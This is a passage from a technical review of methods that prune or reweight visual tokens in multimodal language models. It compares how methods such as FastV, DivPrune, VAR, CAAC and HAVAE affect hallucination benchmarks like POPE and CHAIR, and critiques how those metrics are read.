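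These gains may come from the places freed for ordinary tokens, so they don't show that the sinks were misleading the model. Merging six tokens into one frees five places, which is 8 percent of a 64-token budget and 16 percent of a 32-token budget. If the freed places help, the gain should be larger with the smaller budget. When Li, Hu and colleagues added their filter to VisionZip, relative performance on MMBench did rise more with 32 tokens (2.6 percentage points) than with 64 (2.0 points). Keeping the sinks and allowing five extra tokens would show how much of the benefit comes from the freed places.

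### Alive, sink and dead tokens

Kim and colleagues used EmbedLens to examine what kinds of tokens pruning methods delete. EmbedLens compares each visual token with the language model's input vectors for words. Its developers had divided the visual tokens of LLaVA-style models into three types. "Alive" tokens carry information specific to the image, sinks have unusually large values, and "dead" tokens, which form a large group, are nearly identical across images and don't resemble any word.

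In LLaVA-1.5-7B, DivPrune deleted more sink and dead tokens than FastV and DART, which tended to keep sinks. But it did better on only some of the ten benchmarks, so the mix of token roles did not predict the scores.

The researchers then kept half of the visual tokens and protected the tokens in one role at a time from deletion. Protecting alive tokens raised the average score by 1.1 to 1.3 percent for all three methods. Protecting the encoder's sinks changed it by at most 0.2 percent. Protecting dead tokens made almost no difference for FastV and DART, but raised DivPrune's average by 0.93 percent.

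That last gain is hard to judge because some of the benchmarks were reduced versions. The MMBench scores differ by amounts consistent with a set of only 132 questions, where one more correct answer would raise the score by about 1 percent.

If the effect is real, it could come from how attention is divided among the tokens. A single dead token receives little attention, but there are so many that together they receive about as much as the alive tokens. Deleting many of them changes how attention is divided among the rest. Kim and colleagues do not conclude that dead tokens contain useful visual information or play a necessary structural role.

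### Whether pruning raises or lowers hallucination

A pruned model can score lower on POPE without hallucinating more. Tan and colleagues found that pruned models' errors on POPE are mostly omissions, where the model answers "no" about an object that is present. Suppose a test asks about 100 present and 100 absent objects, and a pruned model says "yes" to 30 of the present ones and 2 of the absent ones. Its F1 is 45, although it hallucinated only two objects.

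This also helps explain why FastV's published results vary so much. For LLaVA-1.5-7B with 64 tokens, Baek and colleagues list a POPE score of 35.5 and Li, Hu and colleagues list 48.0, while Tan and colleagues report an accuracy of 71.1 percent. Often answering "no" lowers a model's F1 much more than its accuracy. Differences between versions of FastV probably explain some of the remaining variation.

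Free descriptions are a better test, provided that researchers also measure how many real objects the model mentions. Tan and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 images in detail:

| Tokens kept | Objects mentioned | Real objects covered | CHAIR-I | CHAIR-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 576 | 2,205 | 76.6% | 24.7 | 60.6 |
| 128, FastV | 1,693 | 63.3% | 19.1 | 41.9 |
| 64, FastV | 1,458 | 51.3% | 23.7 | 45.2 |
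| 64, class-token attention | 1,864 | 65.0% | 24.5 | 54.1 |
| 64, random | 1,946 | 65.0% | 27.6 | 56.8 |
| 64, DivPrune | 2,194 | 74.3% | 26.7 | 60.4 |

With 64 tokens, FastV reduced CHAIR-S by 15 points, mostly because the model said less. The table implies that mentions of hallucinated objects fell by 37 percent and mentions of real objects by 33 percent. The improvement was more genuine with 128 tokens, where hallucinated mentions fell by about 41 percent and real ones by 17 percent.

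Baek and colleagues found that diversity-based pruning increased hallucination in the same model. With 64 tokens, DivPrune raised CHAIR-I from 13.9 to 18.0, while coverage of real objects fell slightly, from 78.7 to 76.4 percent. FasterVLM, which uses attention to choose tokens, lowered CHAIR-I to 13.5, but coverage fell to 69.3 percent. DivPrune rarely loses an object completely, so it avoids false "no" answers and does well on POPE, but it does badly on CHAIR because its descriptions include more invented objects.

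The researchers then replaced some of DivPrune's 64 tokens with high-attention ones. With half replaced, CHAIR-I fell from 18.0 to 14.5, while coverage fell only from 76.4 to 73.7 percent. They conclude that high-attention tokens carry more reliable information. Alternatively, a very diverse set may contain isolated patches from many different things, and a patch may be harder to identify without its neighbours. Keeping small clusters of neighbouring low-attention tokens could test the two explanations.

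*VASparse* (Zhuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that even light pruning does harm. When FastV kept 75 percent of the tokens and descriptions were limited to 64 words or word fragments, CHAIR-I rose from 7.2 to 8.5 in LLaVA-1.5 and from 12.2 to 16.7 in MiniGPT-4. It is unclear why there was more hallucination here, with a quarter of the tokens removed, than in Tan and colleagues' test of FastV, with more than three quarters removed. The length limit may matter, since it restricts the test to the start of a description, and the two versions of FastV may differ.

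### Removing tokens believed to mislead

Pruning for speed deletes visual tokens that seem unnecessary. Other methods delete tokens that seem harmful, as EAZY does with the few that a hallucinated word attends to. Good results after pruning for speed show that the deleted tokens were redundant. To show that tokens were misleading, a method has to get better results by deleting them than by keeping all tokens or deleting the same number of others.

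Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026) make the second kind of claim in *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*. They argue that some visual tokens fit poorly with the language model's representation of text and make its output unpredictable. Their method, OOD-VTP, measures fit by the strongest attention between each visual token and any token in the second half of the text, then deletes the visual tokens with the lowest values. FastV uses a similar signal but prunes after layer 2, whereas OOD-VTP works best in the middle layers.

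The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. HallusionBench is a set of questions designed to provoke hallucinations and visual illusions. VTW removes all visual tokens after a certain layer.

| Method | CHAIR-I | CHAIR-S | HallusionBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.82 | 23.4 | 59.7 |
| FastV | 0.78 | 22.6 | 53.5 |
| VTW | 0.50 | 14.6 | 43.5 |
| OOD-VTP | 0.59 | 15.4 | 60.5 |

OOD-VTP improves on the full model in all three columns, but the gain on HallusionBench is under one point. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, CHAIR-S fell from 28.6 to 25.4, but HallusionBench accuracy also fell, from 52.7 to 51.7. VTW has the best CHAIR scores and by far the worst accuracy, so a low CHAIR score here may just mean that a model names fewer objects. The CHAIR-I values are also strange and were probably not calculated in the usual way. If 23 percent of captions contain a hallucination and only 0.82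 percent of mentioned objects are hallucinated, each caption must mention at least 28 objects on average.

The comparison with other deletions is better evidence. Deleting the best-fitting tokens made the results much worse, and random deletion fell in between, so the choice of tokens matters. But the results would rank the same way if the method deleted tokens that were merely unimportant. Only the improvement over the full model suggests that the deleted tokens were harmful, and for hallucination that improvement is small or hard to interpret.

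VASparse also reduces hallucination by dropping tokens, but its main selection applies to the words the model has already written, and the visual tokens stay. For each earlier word *i*, it computes

$$\delta_i = (q \cdot K_i)^2 + \lambda P_i$$

where *q* is the current query, *K<sub>i</sub>* is the word's key, *P<sub>i</sub>* reflects how much the word attended to the image, and *λ* is 0.1. It keeps the 90 percent with the highest scores and merges the others into clusters. Two further steps reduce attention to text sinks and contrast the model's word scores with scores from an input in which half of the visual tokens are masked. The contrast favours words that depend on the image.

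On LLaVA-1.5, VASparse lowered CHAIR-S to 18.5, from 22.2 with greedy decoding and 20.0 with beam search. Beam search is the fairer comparison because VASparse uses it too. CHAIR-S was 21.4 without the contrast step, which is worse than beam search alone, and 19.8 without the selection of words. Dropping words therefore seems to help only when combined with the contrast, and the result is weak evidence about whether any visual token was misleading. VASparse was slightly slower than beam search but about 13 times as fast as HALC, another method for reducing hallucination.

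### Confidence when the evidence is missing

After pruning, the input contains no sign that tokens were removed. Tan and colleagues show the effect with a photograph largely filled by a bus. With all 576 tokens, LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly says there is a bus. The 64 tokens that receive the most attention from the class token cover only 3 percent of the bus's area, and given only those, the model says there is no bus, with a confidence of 0.96. The tokens kept by coverage selection cover 12 percent of the bus's area, and with them the model answers correctly.

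Confidence here means the probability of the chosen answer, "yes" or "no". To see whether the bus was typical, the researchers used COCO's outlines to measure how much of each object remained after pruning in 4,053 POPE questions. Across seven selectors, with 64 or 128 tokens kept, the object lost all of its tokens in 4,557 cases. In these cases, the pruned model had an accuracy of 17 percent and an average confidence of 0.82, compared with 59 percent and 0.80 for the full model on the same questions.

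With 64 tokens kept, FastV removed the whole object in 31 percent of questions, and pruning by class-token attention did so in 12 percent. Methods based on coverage or diversity did so in 1 to 7 percent. Of the answers given with a confidence of at least 0.9, 24 percent were wrong with FastV, compared with 5.7 percent with the full model.

Small objects are both easier to lose and harder to recognise, so these numbers alone don't prove that the missing tokens caused the errors. To test this, the researchers edited the sets of kept tokens. Where a selector had removed all of an object's tokens, they replaced up to eight kept tokens with tokens from the object. For coverage selection, they did the reverse and replaced all the object's tokens with others. As a control, they made the same number of swaps but left the object's tokens alone.

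| Selector (64 tokens) | Edit | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-token attention | Object tokens added | 504 | 12.5% | 61.7% | 13.3% |
| FastV | Object tokens added | 1,260 | 5.0% | 64.6% | 5.2% |
| Coverage | Object tokens removed | 3,567 | 83.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% |

This is strong evidence that a handful of tokens can decide an answer once most of the others have been removed. With the object tokens restored, accuracy was close to the full model's 57.1 and 68.1 percent on the same two sets of questions. The control also rules out that any small change to the input would have had this effect, which EAZY's experiments do not. A third of the answers were still correct without the object's tokens, and average confidence in that test fell only from 0.87 to 0.78. The model may have relied on the contextual prior, or on information that the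 encoder had copied into neighbouring tokens.

Rescaling the confidence afterwards helps only partly. Temperature scaling, a standard method, makes all the probabilities more or less extreme so that they match the overall accuracy better. But on yes-or-no questions it can't change how the answers rank by confidence, so a wrong answer that had higher confidence than a correct one still does.

### A token budget that depends on confidence

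Tan and colleagues then used confidence to decide how many tokens each question gets. The model first answers with 64 tokens. If its confidence is below a threshold, it answers again with all 576. They set the threshold on a sample of images for which they also have the full model's answers:

$$\hat\tau = \min\left\{\tau : \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{j=1}^{n} L_j(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon\right\}$$

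Here *n* is the number of images in the sample, and *L<sub>j</sub>*(*τ*) is the share of questions about image *j* for which the final answer at threshold *τ* differs from the full model's. The target *ε* is the highest acceptable average of this share. With 250 images and a target of 2 percent, the sample average must be about 1.6 percent or less. This margin guarantees that the expected share for a new image stays within the target, as long as new images come from the same source as the sample.

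The guarantee holds for any selector, but the amount of computation varies widely. With coverage selection, 17.5 percent of POPE questions needed a second answer. The first pass processes about a fifth as many input tokens as the full model, and the second answers bring the total to a little over a third. In batches of 32, the 9,000 questions took 207 seconds instead of 477. With FastV, the total was 105 percent of the full model's tokens, because so many of its wrong answers had high confidence that the threshold had to be very high.

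The guarantee covers agreement with the full model, so objects the full model hallucinates will usually remain in the pruned model's answers. The savings are also smaller on harder questions. On GQA, where pruning changes more answers, the coverage- and diversity-based methods needed 72 to 80 percent of the full model's input tokens to meet the same target.

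## Trials that reweight attention

Attention reweighting changes how much attention each token receives but keeps every token in the input. Most of these methods try to give the image more influence over each word, usually without retraining the model. They often reduce hallucination in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, in one case by more than half. The improvements are usually smaller in newer models, and there is little evidence that these improvements come from taking attention away from sinks.

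### Moving attention from sinks to the rest of the image

Hiding the visual sinks barely affected LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers, so Kang and colleagues reasoned that the sinks' attention would be more useful on other tokens. Their method, Visual Attention Redistribution (VAR), selects attention heads for each word and then moves attention within them.

VAR ignores heads that give less than 20 percent of their attention to the image. For the others, it calculates how much of the visual attention falls on ordinary tokens:

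$$r = \frac{\sum_{j \in V \setminus S} \alpha_j}{\sum_{j \in V} \alpha_j}$$

Here *V* is the set of visual tokens, *S* is the set of sinks and *α<sub>j</sub>* is the attention weight on token *j*. VAR selects heads where *r* is at least 0.5 for hallucination benchmarks, 0.8 for general ones and 0.9 for tests of visual detail. A word that the model has to read from the image, such as "Subway" on a sign, usually has more selected heads than a word like "in".

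In the selected heads, VAR takes 60 percent of the attention on every sink and divides it among the ordinary visual tokens in proportion to their existing weights:

$$\Omega = 0.6 \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_j, \qquad \alpha_j \leftarrow \alpha_j + \Omega\, \frac{\alpha_j}{\sum_{i \in V \setminus S} \alpha_i} \quad \text{for } j \in V \setminus S$$

The set *S* includes text sinks as well as visual ones. This matters a lot, as an invented row of attention weights shows:

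| Tokens | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Text sink | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Other text | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Visual sink | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Patches on the relevant object | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Other visual tokens | 0.20 | 0.42 |

The head qualifies because *r* is 0.30/0.35, or 0.86. VAR takes 0.33 of the attention from the sinks, and 0.30 of that comes from the text sink. Real heads are probably similar, because a threshold of 0.8 selects only heads where visual sinks hold at most a fifth of the visual attention. So VAR may mostly move attention from text to the image, even though the idea behind it started with visual sinks.

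VAR also leaves the relevant object's share of the attention on ordinary visual tokens unchanged. It multiplies the weight of every such token by the same factor (2.1 in this example), so the object's share is a third both before and after.

Kang and colleagues tested VAR on six models. The table shows three of them:

| Model | CHAIR-S | POPE F1 | GQA | MMVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.0 → 43.2 | 85.9 → 86.5 | 62.0 → 63.5 | 3.3 → 9.3 |
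| Qwen2-VL-7B | 30.5 → 30.1 | 87.0 → 87.4 | 64.5 → 64.7 | 52.1 → 55.6 |
| InternVL2-8B | 32.4 → 31.8 | 86.9 → 87.5 | 63.2 → 63.5 | 51.3 → 56.7 |

The results improved on every benchmark in all six models, but mostly by small amounts. The larger gains on MMVP come from only 300 images, in pairs that CLIP can hardly tell apart. On MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 grades 96 answers, Qwen2-VL's average score rose from 2.41 to 4.09, but the share of answers with a hallucination fell only from 44.1 to 43.5 percent, which makes the result hard to interpret.

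The choice of heads was essential. Moving attention in every head left LLaVA-1.5-7B unable to produce answers, and it scored zero on all three benchmarks in that test. Where the freed attention goes also matters. Giving it only to text tokens lowered the F1 on POPE to 70.3, while dividing it between text and image tokens raised the F1 to 86.2, a gain about half as large as VAR's.

### Evening out attention, and boosting it when the model is unsure

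Confidence-Aware Attention Calibration (CAAC), from Fazli and colleagues, does change how attention is spread over the image. The method first records each head's attention to a meaningless image. Tokens that receive a lot of attention there presumably do so because of a built-in bias, so CAAC lowers their weights for real images:

$$a'_j = (1-\beta)\, a_j + \beta\, \tilde a_j, \qquad \tilde a_j \propto \frac{a_j}{b_j}$$

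Here *a<sub>j</sub>* is the attention on visual token *j* for the real image, *b<sub>j</sub>* is the attention on the same position for the meaningless image, and *β* controls the strength of the correction. Suppose three tokens receive 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 for a photograph, and 0.08, 0.01 and 0.01 for the meaningless image. With *β* = 0.5 and the total kept at 0.10, the corrected weights are about 0.038, 0.047 and 0.016. The second token now has the largest weight because it received three times as much attention for the photograph as for the meaningless image.

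This is the intended calculation, but the published formula doesn't keep the total constant. It multiplies the weights by a calibration vector whose entries are also very small, which would reduce total visual attention from 0.10 to about 0.0014 for the meaningless image in this example. The code presumably rescales the result.

CAAC applies this correction in the first ten layers, with *β* = 0.7 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.5 for InstructBLIP. Values of 0.9 and above, which force attention to be nearly even, often damaged the text.

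The other half of CAAC responds to the model's confidence. If the most probable next token has a probability *p* below 0.25, the method runs that step again with the attention scores of all visual tokens multiplied by

$$\lambda = p + 1.5\,(1-p)$$

The boost applies only when *p* is below 0.25, so *λ* is always between 1.375 and 1.5, which makes the boost close to an on-off switch. Because the multiplication happens before the softmax, a token with a negative score receives less attention instead of more, the same problem as in the scaling experiments by Choi and colleagues.

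Fazli and colleagues give both the share of real objects that the descriptions mention and their average length, which makes their results on 500 COCO images unusually informative:

| Model | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Real objects mentioned | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.2 → 39.2 | 17.6 → 10.4 | 73.8% → 73.9% | 103.9 → 81.9 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 55.6 → 37.4 | 16.6 → 10.8 | 71.1% → 72.6% | 111.2 → 88.4 |

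The descriptions became about a fifth shorter without losing real objects from COCO's list. Hallucinated objects tend to appear late in a description, so some of the improvement could still come from stopping earlier, after naming the main objects.

The results on AMBER help separate these effects. With a limit of 512 tokens, the share of LLaVA-1.5's responses with a hallucination fell from 48.1 to 24.8 percent, but coverage of annotated objects also fell, from 50.4 to 47.6 percent. With a limit of 64 tokens, which should leave much less room for differences in length, the share with a hallucination fell from 31.0 to 19.7 percent and coverage rose slightly, from 44.5 to 45.4 percent. This is fairly good evidence that CAAC does more than shorten the text. For InstructBLIP with the 64-token limit, the share with a hallucination fell from 36.0 to 20.3 percent, while coverage fell by half a percentage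 point.

### Strengthening selected heads

Chen and colleagues add attention to the image without taking it from any particular token. Their method, HAVAE, uses heads that attend strongly to visual tokens other than the inert ones. To find these heads, they run the model on 500 COCO images and sum this attention in each head whenever the model generates the name of an object that is in the image. They then select the 450 heads with the highest averages, or 44 percent of the 1,024 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Heads chosen from only ten images worked almost as well.

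In each selected head *h*, the method then adds part of the average over all *H* heads in the layer:

$$A^{h}_{j} \leftarrow A^{h}_{j} + \alpha\, \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h'=1}^{H} \big|A^{h'}_{j}\big|$$

Here *A<sub>j</sub><sup>h</sup>* is head *h*'s attention to visual token *j*, and *α* is 0.6 for long descriptions in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.1 for short answers. Chen and colleagues call *A* an attention weight, but weights are never negative after the softmax, so the absolute value suggests that the edit applies to the scores before it.

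HAVAE uses the inert visual tokens to choose heads but doesn't suppress them, since its edit covers every visual token. Chen and colleagues added a penalty on attention to inert tokens and found no benefit. CHAIR-S was 18.2 without the penalty and between 19.0 and 20.2 with it. This is direct evidence that the improvement doesn't depend on removing attention from these tokens.

| Model | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | F1 of mentioned objects |
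|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.2 → 18.2 | 14.2 → 3.8 | 76.4 → 76.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 41.6 → 21.8 | 11.1 → 5.0 | 79.3 → 79.8 |
| Shikra-7B | 56.8 → 15.8 | 14.8 → 5.0 | 75.4 → 71.8 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 28.2 → 21.8 | 8.8 → 6.9 | 73.7 → 72.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 27.6 → 22.8 | 8.8 → 6.2 | 79.2 → 79.4 |

The F1 in the last column combines the accuracy of the mentioned objects with the share of real objects that the description mentions. F1 can therefore stay stable when a description leaves out more real objects, if accuracy rises. Assuming that accuracy here means one minus CHAIR-I, we estimate from F1 that the share of real objects mentioned fell from about 69 to 64 percent in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from about 68 to 58 percent in Shikra, but only from about 70 to 69 percent in Qwen2-VL. The largest reductions in hallucination therefore came with some loss of detail.

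The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B were more favourable on AMBER. Coverage rose from 50.6 to 51.7 percent, and the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 27.4 to 20.2 percent. In Shikra, that share fell from 49.7 to 17.8 percent, but coverage also fell by two percentage points.

CHAIR-S can be misleading on its own. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the heads with the most visual attention, including attention to inert tokens, LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR-S fell to 7.8. But its F1 also fell, to 65.8, which would mean that the descriptions mentioned only about half of the real objects.

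Excluding inert tokens when choosing heads clearly helps HAVAE, but methods that do not identify sinks also work well. In the same tests, PAI, which boosts attention to all visual tokens, reached a CHAIR-S of 23.8 and an F1 of 76.8. With beam search, the two methods' CHAIR-S scores were even closer, at 21.6 for PAI and 20.0 for HAVAE. Most of the reduction in hallucinations may therefore come from increasing attention to the image as a whole.

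### Two methods called SAGE

Two groups each published a method called SAGE in 2026. The March method reacts to text sinks in the answer, and the October method directs attention to a chosen region of the image.

In *SAGE: Sink-Aware Grounded Decoding*, Shukla and Kira (2026) define sinks as punctuation marks and conjunctions such as "and", and report that 88.4 percent of hallucination errors occur within five steps after one. They interpret sinks as points where the model moves from one idea to the next and may lose its connection to the image. The figure is less striking because these tokens are common. If one appeared every eight tokens, 62.5 percent of all positions would be within five steps after one.

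Whenever the model writes a sink token, the method collects the nouns and adjectives written since the previous one. It makes two maps of the image. One shows where the sink token attends in the middle layers, and the other uses gradients to estimate which regions influenced the collected words. If the overlap between the maps is above 0.5, the method sharpens the attention to the image. Otherwise, it spreads the attention more widely so the model can draw on other regions.

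| Version | LLaVA-1.5-7B CHAIR-S | Qwen2-VL-7B CHAIR-S |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.3 | 21.1 |
| Check every ten tokens instead of at sinks | 39.4 | 34.6 |
| No gradient map | 47.4 | 38.3 |
| Best competing method | 25.7 | 20.1 |

The gradient map seems to matter most, and checking at punctuation works much better than checking at fixed intervals. On AMBER, LLaVA-1.5 with the method covered 57.2 percent of annotated objects, compared with 52.6 percent for the best competitor, so its low CHAIR score probably isn't just due to mentioning fewer objects. However, the main results don't include the unmodified models, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

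The paper is also inconsistent. The main text multiplies attention by a number above 1 to sharpen it and below 1 to spread it, but the settings in the appendix are reversed. The appendix also gives LLaVA-1.5 a CHAIR-S of 29.7 with the chosen settings and a limit of 512 tokens. The main score of 21.3 is an average over limits of 256 and 512, so the score at 256 would have to be 12.9. Such a large gap is surprising, since LLaVA-1.5's descriptions are usually about 100 words long, well below either limit.

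Song and Yoo developed the October method, Sink-Aware Guided Emphasis, after finding that LLaVA-1.5's attention follows the question best in the middle layers. A separate vision model first selects a region of the image. CLIP chooses patches that match the question, while two alternatives, ViT and DINOv3, choose prominent patches without using the question. In one layer, the method then changes every visual token's attention score *s<sub>j</sub>*:

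$$s'_j = \begin{cases} s_j + 5 & \text{inside the region} \\ s_j - 2 & \text{outside the region} \end{cases}$$

Because the softmax takes exponentials, this increases the attention on a token inside the region, relative to one elsewhere in the image, by a factor of *e*<sup>7</sup>, or about 1,100. Suppose a head gives 70 percent of its attention to text, 5 percent to the region and 25 percent to the rest of the image. Afterward, the region receives about 91 percent, text 9 percent and the rest of the image less than half of 1 percent.

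Song and Yoo's main results use whichever layer scored best on each benchmark, so they are an upper limit on what the method can achieve. A fairer test used layer 24 of LLaVA-1.5-7B throughout, which the researchers had chosen from attention patterns alone. They also included a control that emphasised an equal number of random tokens:

| Benchmark | Unmodified | Selected region | Random region |
|---|---|---|---|
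| TextVQA | 44.0 | 54.6 | 43.1 |
| GQA | 57.1 | 62.3 | 57.0 |
| POPE F1 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| ScienceQA | 68.1 | 68.6 | 68.0 |

The control shows that the improvement depends on which tokens the method emphasises. It also suggests that one layer's attention matters little, since directing most of it to random tokens lowered scores by at most about one point on these benchmarks.

The gains on TextVQA and GQA are large, but the unmodified scores are surprisingly low. Kang and colleagues report 58.2 on TextVQA and 62.0 on GQA for the same unmodified model, so SAGE raises GQA to about the usual level and leaves TextVQA below it. The method may be correcting a weakness of this test set-up, such as the way it words the questions. In Qwen2-VL-7B, even choosing the best layer for each benchmark raised TextVQA by only 0.2 points and GQA by 0.3.

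Changing very early layers hurt accuracy. LLaVA-1.5 averaged 19 percent accuracy on TextVQA when the method changed two of them and 2 percent when it changed three. The method uses the same region for the entire answer, which suits a question about a sign better than a description of a whole scene.

### Giving encoder sinks more influence

Luo and colleagues try to make better use of V-sinks, the vision encoder's sinks, because they carry information about the whole scene. Their simplest method moves these tokens to the front of the visual sequence. A token in the language model can only draw on earlier positions, so the new order lets every later visual token use the information in the V-sinks. In the original order, most other patches come before a V-sink near the bottom of the image, so they can't use it.

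Moving the V-sinks to the front requires no training, and Luo and colleagues report improvements in several models, particularly on tasks that require a general understanding of the image. But the move changes tokens' positions in the sequence as well as their access to information. Moving the same number of ordinary tokens to the front would show whether the improvement depends on what the V-sinks contain.

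Their other method, DIYSink, requires training. It uses separate projectors for V-sinks and other tokens, because a single projector may not suit both. For each question, one version has the model reason in words about whether to use the V-sinks, the other tokens or both, while another uses a small trained network to weight the two groups.

Luo and colleagues tested DIYSink with two vision encoders and several language models, including Qwen2.5. They report consistent gains, including on mathematics, logic and geometry. DIYSink changes the projector and adds trained parts, so these gains are weaker evidence about attention to sinks than gains from editing an existing model would be.

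Choi and colleagues took a related approach, training gates for individual layers because no fixed setting had worked best in all their scaling tests.

### Using attention to choose where to look again

An attention map can also help a model without permanent changes to its attention. Zhang and colleagues first removed the sinks from the map by editing their keys. They then cropped the image around the most-attended region and ran the model again with the crop.

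In the 28 comparisons that used both kinds of map, the cleaned map improved accuracy by an average of 4.1 points and the raw map by 2.9 points. Removing the sinks therefore helps, but the raw map achieves about 70 percent of the gain. Looking again also takes more computation than editing attention, because the model has to process another image.

Cropping an image can give the model information that reweighting attention cannot. If a small sign covers only two patches, increasing the attention on their tokens doesn't add detail about the letters. Cropping and enlarging the sign before encoding can spread it over many more patches and preserve details missing from the original tokens.

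### Does more attention to the right object help?

Zhang and colleagues also tested the central assumption behind many reweighting methods. They forced the attention freed from the visual sinks onto the image instead of letting it go to the text sink. Attention to the target object rose by a factor of up to 2.6, but accuracy did not change.

This is strong evidence that the sinks did not cause wrong answers by taking attention away from the target, at least in the models and tasks Zhang and colleagues tested. It also fits their finding that models can answer incorrectly even when the most-attended token is on the right object. More attention won't help if the token lacks the necessary detail or the model misinterprets it.

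Reweighting still improves results elsewhere. One possible explanation is that the models differ. Much of the evidence for large improvements comes from LLaVA-1.5 and other models from 2023, which may underuse information that newer models already use well. This would explain why HAVAE reduced CHAIR-S by 30 points in LLaVA-1.5-7B but by less than 5 points in Qwen2-VL-7B. However, Qwen2-VL started with a much lower score, so it had less room to improve.

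The choice of heads could also matter. Extra attention to the image may have little effect in heads that attend mostly to sinks, because those heads don't seem to locate the target. VAR and HAVAE strengthen heads that already attend to ordinary visual tokens, and VAR stopped working completely when it changed every head. A useful test would add the same amount of attention to the target in each group of heads separately.

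The tasks are also very different. Zhang and colleagues used questions about an object in the image, so the wording already identifies what to look for. In a long description, the model has to select what to mention next, and the text so far can bias it towards objects that usually occur together. More attention to the image might counteract this bias without helping the model read small details. The results for HAVAE and CAAC fit this explanation fairly well, because both methods have large effects on long descriptions. CAAC's improvement on POPE is harder to explain this way, because the answers are only one word. In LLaVA-1.5, the F1 for random absent objects rose from 81.9 to 87.8.

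That POPE result also depends on a relatively low baseline. Fazli and colleagues report a baseline F1 of about 80, while Kang and colleagues report 85.9 for the unmodified model, averaged over all three settings. As with Song and Yoo's results on GQA, some of the improvement may only bring the model up to the performance other researchers get without modifying it.

Finally, reweighting may make the model more cautious. The estimated loss of real objects with HAVAE and the shorter descriptions with CAAC both point in this direction, although neither method's improvement seems to come entirely from saying less. The table compares what the papers report about descriptions from LLaVA-1.5-7B, along with the cost of each method:

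| Method | CHAIR-S | Real objects mentioned on COCO | Length | Added computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | 45.0 → 43.2 | Not reported | Not reported | No extra passes |
| CAAC | 55.2 → 39.2 | 73.8% → 73.9% | 21% shorter | Second pass for 14% of tokens |
| HAVAE | 48.2 → 18.2 | About 69% → 64% (estimate) | Not reported | No extra passes |
| Shukla and Kira's SAGE | 21.3 after the change | Not reported | Not reported | 10.8% more time |

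The rows are only roughly comparable. For example, Kang and colleagues report a CHAIR-S of 20.6 for the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-13B, while Chen and colleagues report 41.6. VAR's "after" score for that model is therefore lower than HAVAE's, even though HAVAE reduced hallucination far more in its own test.

A better comparison would run all the methods on the same images and cut the unmodified model's descriptions to the same length as the edited ones. It would also need a control that boosts attention to the image by the same amount without using information about sinks. PAI comes close to such a control, but it also contrasts predictions with and without the image, so its results combine the two effects.

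The newest models in these trials are still small. Song and Yoo tested the 2-billion-parameter InternVL3, while the newest models tested with the other methods are mostly Qwen2-VL-7B or InternVL2-8B. Song and Yoo's method raised InternVL3's TextVQA score from 47.6 to 73.5 when DINOv3 chose the region, but only to 47.8 when ViT did, even though neither used the question and both results came from the best layer. The gain is hard to attribute to the model's attention alone because it depends so heavily on what chose the region.
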